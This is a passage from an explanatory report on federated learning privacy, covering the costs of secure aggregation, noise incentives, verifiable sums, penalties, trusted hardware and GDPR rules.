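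But the operator's saving can be very small too. In the earlier example with 1,000 phones and 10% dropouts, reducing each phone's neighbours from 70 to 10 saves the server about 1.7 minutes of computation per round. Over 500 rounds, it saves 14 hours on one processor thread, or less than a dollar at a cloud price of five cents per hour. If a fifth of the phones colluded with the server, the change would expose about 2,500 updates. Even the original protocol, with 999 neighbours per phone, would need only about 225 hours of server computation, which would cost roughly eleven dollars. An operator is therefore more likely to lower its settings because of delays, failed rounds or engineering work than because of the price of computation.

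### Why noise creates the opposite pressure

Most research on how participants choose their own protection deals with noise for differential privacy, where the incentives are reversed. MPC takes time and network traffic but doesn't change the sum. Noise takes almost no work to generate, but it makes the shared model less accurate. A participant that adds more noise gets all of the extra privacy, while the loss of accuracy affects everyone.

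If one of ten hospitals doubles its noise, the error in the average due to noise rises by 14%, compared with only 0.15% if one of 1,000 phones does the same. But if every participant doubles their noise, the error doubles whatever the size of the group. Each participant therefore has reason to add more noise than the group would want, and that reason gets stronger as the group grows.

*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* describes such a competition, in which participants who trust neither the server nor one another all want to add as much noise as possible, and the errors accumulate at the server. The survey suggests spreading the noise over the participants and protecting the sum, which helps as long as enough of them are honest and do not compete to add more noise.

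Participants have a reason to keep MPC strong, because it lets them add less noise to their updates. Suppose a phone needs noise of size 1 to hide its update from the server. If 1,000 phones each add this much, the noise in the sum has a size of about 32, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, only the sum needs noise of size 1, so each phone can add about 0.03. If an operator weakens secure aggregation, participants who know about it may add more noise, and the harm to the model could outweigh the computation saved.

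### Games in which participants choose their protection

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, model privacy as a game between participants and a semi-honest server that tries to reconstruct their data. Each participant decides how far to distort its update, and its payoff is

*U* = η_m · accuracy − η_p · leakage − η_c · cost,

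where all three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and the weights η express how much the participant cares about each. The server decides how much computation to spend on its attack. It gains from the leakage and pays for the computation.

A distortion of size Δ carries a penalty of Δ^*x* for the participant. For noise, *x* is large. If it is 3, a distortion of 0.1 carries a penalty of only 0.001. For encryption, *x* may be close to zero, and if it is 0.1, the penalty for the same distortion is 0.79.

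In the payoff estimate used to solve the game, accuracy falls with the average distortion, so each participant's own distortion affects accuracy only in proportion to its share of the group. A participant that gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and gains 0.05 in privacy per unit of distortion adds no protection in a group of up to ten. In larger groups, it starts to protect itself because the privacy gain outweighs its own effect on accuracy. With 1,000 participants, the weighted loss of accuracy is only 0.0005 per unit of distortion.

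This result requires *x* to be at least 1, so it covers low-overhead protection such as noise. Zhang and colleagues do not solve the case of high-overhead encryption, which matters for MPC. Their measure of protection also fits masking poorly, because a masked update is about as distorted as an update can be, but the masks cancel in the sum and accuracy doesn't suffer.

The paper also derives conditions under which the server would lose more by attacking than it could gain, even if the updates were unprotected. A participant that was sure these conditions held would lose nothing by lowering its protection. In practice, it would need to know how the server values the data, and the paper relies on an "oracle" that gives the players such estimates.

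*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) proposes a way for the server to resolve the conflict over noise in its favour. A single organisation does best when all the others give up privacy and it keeps its own. To prevent this, the server sells each new version of the model for tokens, which participants earn by adding less noise.

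Suppose a new version costs 10 tokens, and a participant that uses the server's acceptable privacy level, ε = 15, earns exactly 10 per round. A participant that adds more noise earns too few tokens to buy the model. Tokens expire and the server accepts only updates based on a recent version, so this participant has to leave. One that adds less noise gives up privacy without getting a better model. Everyone who stays therefore chooses ε = 15. They stay only while the improvement in each new version is worth more to them than the privacy they give up.

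In simulations with three participants and images of handwritten digits, everyone stayed until the end at ε = 15. At ε = 17 they left after 42 rounds, and at ε = 25 after 10. Pagoti and colleagues chose the formulas for the model's value and the harm from lost privacy that produce these limits, so the results illustrate the scheme but do not measure what organisations would accept. Even ε = 15 gives weak protection, because differential privacy at that level allows one dataset to make an upload about 3.3 million times as likely as another does, and this bound applies to each round separately.

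The scheme depends on participants reporting their noise honestly. Pagoti and colleagues consider lying unlikely because no money is at stake and extra noise would harm the model the participant wants. But their proof assumes that the model's value does not change when one participant adds less noise. If the value also stays the same when one participant adds more, a participant could claim ε = 15, use ε = 5 and keep both its tokens and its privacy.

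With many participants, it becomes impractical to calculate how each responds to every other. In *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, Zhao and Chen (2026) instead have each participant respond only to the average privacy level of all participants. In their model, participants who care more about privacy can choose differently from the rest, and Zhao and Chen prove that a stable combination of choices exists.

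Its experiments provide little support for the method. They use a single random seed, and the model's accuracy on handwritten digits was 9.4%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The privacy guarantee in this test had a δ of 1, so it guaranteed no privacy. Zhao and Chen also analyse a version in which participants add noise to their trained models instead of to the data or gradients, and the only stable outcome is that nobody adds any. Predictions about participants' behaviour thus depend heavily on what they are assumed to be able to change.

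### What is known about actual behaviour

Several surveys state that the overhead of MPC affects participation, but none supports this with data on what participants did. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, write that its computation and communication overhead "may deter parties from collaborating" and make it undesirable for large federations. *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* states that this overhead limits MPC's ability to attract participants.

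The surveys also make much the same claim in similar words, so they probably do not reflect separate observations. In *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, the warning about deterrence follows a description of SecureML, in which two servers train a whole model on secret shares. Secure aggregation requires far less work because it only adds up masked updates, so a hospital that refuses to join a SecureML project might readily accept it.

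Refusing to join is also different from lowering the security setting, although it can lead to it. Suppose a small hospital expects a benefit of 1.5 from the shared model. Full protection would impose an overhead of 2, so the hospital does not join. A lower setting would add no overhead but carry an expected harm of 1, so the hospital would gain 0.5 by joining. A consortium that wants this hospital's data therefore has a reason to lower the setting for everyone. This pressure comes from recruitment and does not require any participant to cheat or hide anything. It is plausible, but the surveys give no example of it.

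The interview evidence is only indirect. Interviews by Kuo and colleagues suggest that engineering work burdens organisations more than traffic does, and a simpler protocol might reduce that work.

The clearest case of overhead affecting protection is Google's decision to run secure aggregation in groups of hundreds of phones. Google made this choice, not the participants, and it affected how many people's updates each sum combined rather than the strength of the cryptography. The shared key pair in the cancer-image study also saved work, but only in an experiment inside one institution's network.

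The Swedish heart-failure pilot, which ended after the privacy authority's review, suggests that participants have reason not to lower the security level. Organisations under this kind of supervision can lose the whole project if protection is weak, which is a much larger loss than the computation they would save.

None of these surveys, games, interviews and cases measures how often participants or operators lower an MPC setting, or whether they do so to save money. Platforms that make MPC optional, such as FeatureCloud, could provide such evidence by publishing how many projects use it and whether projects with larger models or slower connections use it less often.

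## What could keep the security level from falling

A federation can guard against weaker security settings without knowing how often anyone chooses them. It can build minimum settings into its software, let participants check the server's work, penalise cheaters, or move the computation into hardware that runs only approved code. European law also requires appropriate security for personal data, although it lets organisations take the cost of protection into account.

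### Software that refuses to run

In a masking protocol, participants split their own secrets, so each participant's software can count its partners and the shares needed to restore a secret. It can block the upload if, for example, it has fewer than 40 partners or if fewer than 24 shares would be enough to restore a secret. It can also check the length of the keys. These checks add no traffic and take almost no time.

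Once uploading ends and the number of updates in the sum is known, each participant's software can check that number just before releasing the shares that remove the masks. If ten hospitals require at least eight updates and only seven arrive, they withhold their shares and the server learns nothing from the updates.

A higher minimum number of updates makes more rounds fail. If each of ten hospitals misses one round in ten at random, 7% of rounds fail with a minimum of eight updates, 26% with a minimum of nine and 65% with a minimum of ten. On phones, the operator also writes the software that enforces the minimum, and can lower it in the next version. Because the software counts keys, not people, a server could also reach the minimum with fake participants.

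The main objection is that high minimums could drive out participants with old equipment or poor connections, but there is little evidence on this. A joint report on federated learning by Spain's data protection agency and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) notes that training can strain weak devices and that operators have to manage dropouts, but it gives no figures on who leaves. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that Google's earlier secure aggregation protocols did not spread more widely because phones had to stay online through several exchanges of messages.

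Requiring phones to complete several exchanges affects some people more than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 phones have good connections and a 99% chance of completing each exchange, while the other 200 have a 90% chance. In the original masking protocol, a phone has to complete three exchanges for its update to count. About 776 well-connected phones and 146 poorly connected ones would succeed, so the poorly connected phones' share of the updates would fall from 20% to 16%. If one message were enough, their share would be 18.5%. The model would learn less from people with poor connections, even though none of them chose to drop out.

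Other minimums would exclude hardly anyone. Requiring 40 partners instead of 10, for example, adds only about half a second for each phone. Organisations can also help weaker members instead of lowering the setting. In the earlier example, the others could recruit the small hospital by paying it slightly more than the 0.5 it would lose by joining.

### Checking the sum

Minimums in participants' software do not control what a server does with the uploads. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) presents a scheme that lets participants detect a wrong sum. It uses a computation server and a verification server, and different organisations should run the two.

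Each participant shares a key with the verification server. In every round, both use this key and the round number to generate the same list of random numbers. The participant subtracts the list from its update and uploads the result to the computation server. The verification server already has the list, so the participant doesn't have to send it. The computation server adds up the uploads, the verification server adds up the lists, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. Before passing on its total, the verification server masks it in a way that only the participants can undo, so neither server sees the new model.

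To make the sum verifiable, participants also compute a tag for each update. They multiply each entry by the matching number in a secret list and add the products. All participants know this list, but each server knows only half of the key that generates it. Suppose each clinic's update has two entries, the secret list is 3 and 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101.

| | Update | Tag |
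|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 3 | 3 · 7 + 5 · 3 = 36 |
| B | 12, 1 | 3 · 12 + 5 · 1 = 41 |
| C | 5, 4 | 3 · 5 + 5 · 4 = 35 |
| Sum | 24, 8 | 112 → 11 |

The sum of the tags equals the tag of the sum, since 3 · 24 + 5 · 8 is also 112. If the computation server reports 25 and 8, the clinics calculate 115, which leaves a remainder of 14 instead of 11, so they reject the result. They get the sum of the tags from the verification server, so the computation server cannot change it to match a false result. With the much larger numbers that Zhou uses, a false sum has at most about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of passing.

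The scheme also prevents a server from hiding a backdoor in the starting model. Each server sends the participants a random number, and the participants generate the initial weights from both numbers. If they start from an existing model instead, they download it from a public source.

In a test with 1,000 participants, 5% dropouts and 20,000 parameters, each participant computed for 18 milliseconds per round, nearly all of it spent creating and checking the tag. This time grows in proportion to the length of the update, so a million parameters would take about 0.9 seconds. The tag adds only 8 bytes.

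Zhou describes the total traffic as comparable to sending unprotected updates, but this assumes that each unprotected entry takes eight bytes. Unprotected entries usually take four, so protection doubles the upload. Participants could use four-byte entries with protection too, but the proven limit on the chance of a successful forgery would then weaken to about one in four billion.

A single dishonest participant can defeat the check by giving the secret list to a server. A computation server that knows the numbers 3 and 5 can add 5 to the first entry and subtract 3 from the second. It then reports 29 and 5, and the tag is still 3 · 29 + 5 · 5 = 112. Zhou excludes this case by assuming that participants do not help a server forge the result, which is more plausible for ten hospitals than for a thousand phones. Verification schemes can also contain mistakes. Zhou notes that other researchers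 found problems in one earlier scheme, VerSA, and broke the security of another, VOSA.

### What a correct sum leaves open

Even a perfect tag proves only that the total is correct. The two servers could secretly combine their data to read every entry of every update and still deliver the correct sum with a valid tag. Suppose clinic A's first entry is 7 and its random number is 61. The computation server receives 7 − 61 = −54, which becomes 47 after adding 101. The verification server can generate the 61. Together they can compute 47 + 61 = 108 and subtract 101 to get 7.

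A server can prove that it did a certain calculation, but the proof does not show that it did nothing else with the data, because copying a secret leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, a hospital cannot prove that it has deleted an old key, because it could have kept a copy.

Proving that the parties handled secrets safely is much harder than proving that a sum is correct. A federation can spread the secrets among more parties, so that more parties would have to collude to recover them, or it can restrict what the machines holding the secrets can do.

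### Deposits and penalties

A federation can also try to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a hospital saves *s* by lowering a setting, others catch it with probability *p*, and it then pays a penalty *F*. Leaving aside any harm to itself, it has no reason to lower the setting if

*p* · *F* > *s*.

For a saving of €2,000 a year, the penalty has to be larger than the following amounts:

| Chance of detection per year | Minimum penalty |
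|---|---|
| 50% | €4,000 |
| 5% | €40,000 |
| 0.1% | €2 million |
| 0 | No penalty is large enough |

A federation can require members to deposit the money in advance so that it doesn't have to sue them later. But a small hospital may be unable to set aside €40,000, in which case the deposit excludes the same members as a demanding minimum security level would.

False accusations make penalties less effective. If an honest hospital pays the penalty with probability *q*, honesty is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) · *F* > *s*. With a 5% chance of catching a cheater and a 1% chance of punishing an honest member, the penalty has to exceed €50,000, and at that level each honest hospital loses about €500 a year on average. If the check flags honest members as often as cheaters, no penalty makes honesty worthwhile.

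*A Game Theory-Based Incentive Mechanism for Collaborative Security of Federated Learning* (2023) applies incentives to energy organisations that train a model together. They could poison the model with false data, and the committee that checks their models could lie about the results. The paper proposes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed rules automatically, to make honesty the best choice for each side as long as the other is honest. It reports that the mechanism reduces malicious behaviour even when the check is inaccurate, though by the condition above, a less accurate check needs a larger penalty. The mechanism was designed for poisoned models, which a committee can test, whereas secretly copying an update leaves no evidence in the model.

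Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with MPC directly in *A Blockchain-Based Dynamic Game Incentive Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Computation*. They combine rewards with penalties and conclude that honesty becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a rational participant whatever the others do. They divide the rewards by Shapley value, the average amount that a participant adds across all possible orders of joining. Suppose hospital A's data alone produce a model worth 4, B's alone a model worth 2, and both together a model worth 10. A adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so it receives the average, 6. B receives 4 by the same calculation.

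In federated learning, such rewards can conflict with secrecy. To measure what A adds, someone has to compare a model that includes A's update with one that leaves it out. If the server knows both sums, it can subtract one from the other and get A's update. The comparison would therefore have to happen inside the secure computation, which adds overhead to a system meant to avoid the pressure that high overhead creates.

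In the cheaper version of *SettleFL*, the server publishes a fingerprint every round of the payments it owes participants, who compare it with their own records. If someone challenges the server, it must disprove the challenge by a deadline or pay a penalty. Settling the payments for 50 rounds cost about $4 in total, so using a blockchain doesn't have to make such a system expensive.

The paper's argument that participants would check the server is weaker. In its example, a participant earns 2 for training, receives 3 for catching the server and pays 1 to submit a challenge, so checking yields 4 and staying passive yields 2. But the calculation also assumes that the server is honest, in which case there is no bounty and a participant that checks gets 2 minus the cost of checking. A successful challenge adds 2 after the fee, so if checking costs 0.1, it is worthwhile only if the server cheats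 in more than 5% of rounds.

A federation could deal with this by planting false results at random and paying whoever reports them. If 10% of rounds contained planted errors, a hospital that was the only one to report them would earn 0.2 per round on average, twice its cost of checking. Even so, *SettleFL* would protect only the payments, and it explicitly excludes the privacy of participants' data from its scope.

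### Breaches that leave evidence

Some attacks on privacy can be detected. *Secure Linear Aggregation Using Decentralized Threshold Additive Homomorphic Encryption For Federated Learning* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a server that holds encrypted updates and needs *t* participants to decrypt the sum of those updates. The server could instead ask them to decrypt the update of one participant who has dropped out. In the proposed system, a smart contract records the encrypted updates and checks what the server did with them. A server that departs from the agreed calculation can lose money, and the affected participants can receive compensation.

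This works because the server needs help from honest participants to decrypt an update. If it already has *t* accomplices, they can decrypt the update without leaving a record. The contract can also run its check after the training round, when a penalty is too late to keep the update secret.

The table shows how a federation might discover different breaches.

| Breach | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
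| A server reports a wrong sum | A tag that does not match |
| A server sends participants different models | Different fingerprints |
| A server lies about who dropped out | Contradictory signed statements |
| A server asks honest participants to decrypt one update | A public record of its requests |
| An operator sets a low share threshold | Inspection of the participants' software |
| A hospital stores other members' shares carelessly | An audit or a leak |
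| Two servers secretly pool their shares | An insider's report or misuse of the data |

Penalties suit the first five breaches if someone looks for the evidence. For the last two, the chance of detection may be so low that the necessary penalty is larger than any deposit. Rewards for insiders could raise that chance. If five employees know that two servers are pooling shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. Rewards would not help detect an intruder who steals shares from both servers, because the intruder has no colleagues to report the theft.

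### Sealed processors

Trusted execution environments restrict what a machine can do with data, so participants don't have to rely on penalties for misuse. Before sending anything, a participant's device checks a fingerprint of the server's program, which the server's processor computes and signs. This check, called attestation, shows that the server is running the published code. The device then encrypts the participant's data for a sealed area of the processor, where the program decrypts it, computes on the unencrypted data and releases only the result.

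A sealed processor replaces most of the cryptographic work. In the example with 1,000 phones, each phone would need about 4 MB of random numbers to encrypt its update for the processor, instead of 4 GB for its masks. When a phone disconnects, the server leaves out its update and has no masks to repair.

The program can also enforce a minimum that the operator cannot change without being noticed. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference describe a system that analyses data from many devices and releases results from the hardware only if they meet conditions for anonymity. If the operator weakened a condition, the program's fingerprint would change. Devices that accept only publicly logged programs would then refuse the new version unless it was logged, which would leave a public trace of the change.

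Google's public accounts show that its use of trusted hardware has grown. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) suggested that such hardware might become more important. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) argued for it on the grounds that aggregation with MPC scales poorly and is vulnerable to fake participants. Hardware helps against fake participants because the sealed program can add all the noise for differential privacy itself, which protects a real participant even if the other 999 out of 1,000 are fake.

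Google trains Gboard's models on such hardware and now also uses it for analytics, which collects statistics without training a model. Google first deployed this form of analytics in Gboard, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Gascón and Raykova report that the Pixel Recorder app also uses hardware-backed aggregation.

Participants now have to trust the company that makes the processor, such as Intel or AMD, and trust that the published program does what its description says, which somebody has to check by reading it. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that outsiders could discover any subversion of the system's privacy guarantees, as long as the hardware works correctly.

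That condition is the main weakness. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secret data from signals such as the time a calculation takes or the order in which a program uses memory. The attacker does not have to change the program, so its fingerprint stays the same. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly find such weaknesses and will probably find more. A successful attack could expose many people's data at once, because the sealed area holds it in readable form. In Gboard's case, this includes the training text itself.

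Google has designed an analytics system that uses cryptography inside secure hardware. Each phone sends one encrypted message. The server adds up the encrypted data and the encryption keys, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total. An individual's data are never unencrypted in the server's memory, even in the hardware's sealed area. An attacker who breaks the hardware would still have to defeat the encryption, and attestation makes it harder for the operator to run the protocol incorrectly.

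Google plans to use this system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. It has not announced the same design for training Gboard's models, where model updates are much longer than most statistics. Still, the case suggests that high overhead does not always lead to permanently weaker cryptography. Google had relied on hardware alone for some analytics, but it brought back secure aggregation once phones could take part by sending a single message.

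### What European law requires

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk, but the regulation does not prescribe any of these techniques. Organisations have to consider the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes) as examples of suitable measures.

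An operator can therefore cite savings in money or computing time as a reason for weaker protection, but it has to weigh them against the risk. This argument would be hard to make for many of the settings discussed here. Cutting each phone's partners from 70 to 10, for example, would save the server less than a dollar but could expose thousands of updates. Proofs that updates stay within limits could keep a phone busy for 15 minutes, so an operator would have a better case for leaving them out, especially if it had another defence against poisoning. As protocols become more efficient, there is less reason to weaken protection, and a setting that was appropriate in 2017 may no longer be.

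AEPD and EDPS warn operators not to assume that model updates fall outside the GDPR, which applies only to personal data. They consider it difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible, to reconstruct personal data from the updates, but they want organisations to assess the risk case by case when they design the system. If reconstruction is possible, the organisation needs safeguards. Their report lists MPC, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy as options, and also recommends ordinary security measures because no single technique is enough.

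It sets no minimum for the number of participants, the collusion threshold or the share of an update that participants must protect. It also states that it does not represent a policy position of the EDPS. A hospital can use it to decide which questions to ask, but not to find out whether a threshold of five is acceptable.

Fines could provide the penalty that a federation's own rules lack. The GDPR allows fines for violations of Article 32 of up to €10 million or 2% of an organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of €10 million would outweigh a yearly saving of €2,000 if the chance of detection were more than 0.02%. Most fines are far smaller, and member states can limit or rule out fines for public bodies, which include many hospitals. An authority also has to learn about the weak setting before it can impose a fine. But a review can matter even without a fine,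 as it did for the Swedish heart-failure pilot.

The law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their position. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The amendments were therefore not yet law.

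The most important proposal for federated learning was the Commission's change to the definition of personal data, under which information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. The operator of a server that receives only properly masked updates could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to those updates. This might have given operators a reason to use strong MPC, because an operator that could unmask updates would have had a weaker case. But it might also have freed operators from Article 32 based on their own assessment. According to White, the member states rejected this change and want to keep the existing definition.

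In an explanatory passage on Article 32, the Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) describes pseudonymisation as one possible security measure that organisations do not have to apply in every case. The right choice depends on the context, the data and the other safeguards in place. This would confirm the current law's flexible approach and not give operators of federated systems a fixed standard.

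The same passage mentions codes of conduct, which the GDPR already allows industry associations to draw up and submit to an authority for approval. The draft suggests using them to clarify how to apply pseudonymisation in particular sectors, with attention to the needs of small companies. An association of hospitals could do the same for federated learning. Its code could set a minimum number of updates per sum and a collusion threshold, and require different organisations to run the servers. Members would then know what to build into their software, and an authority could check a system against these requirements instead of judging each operator's account of what it could afford.
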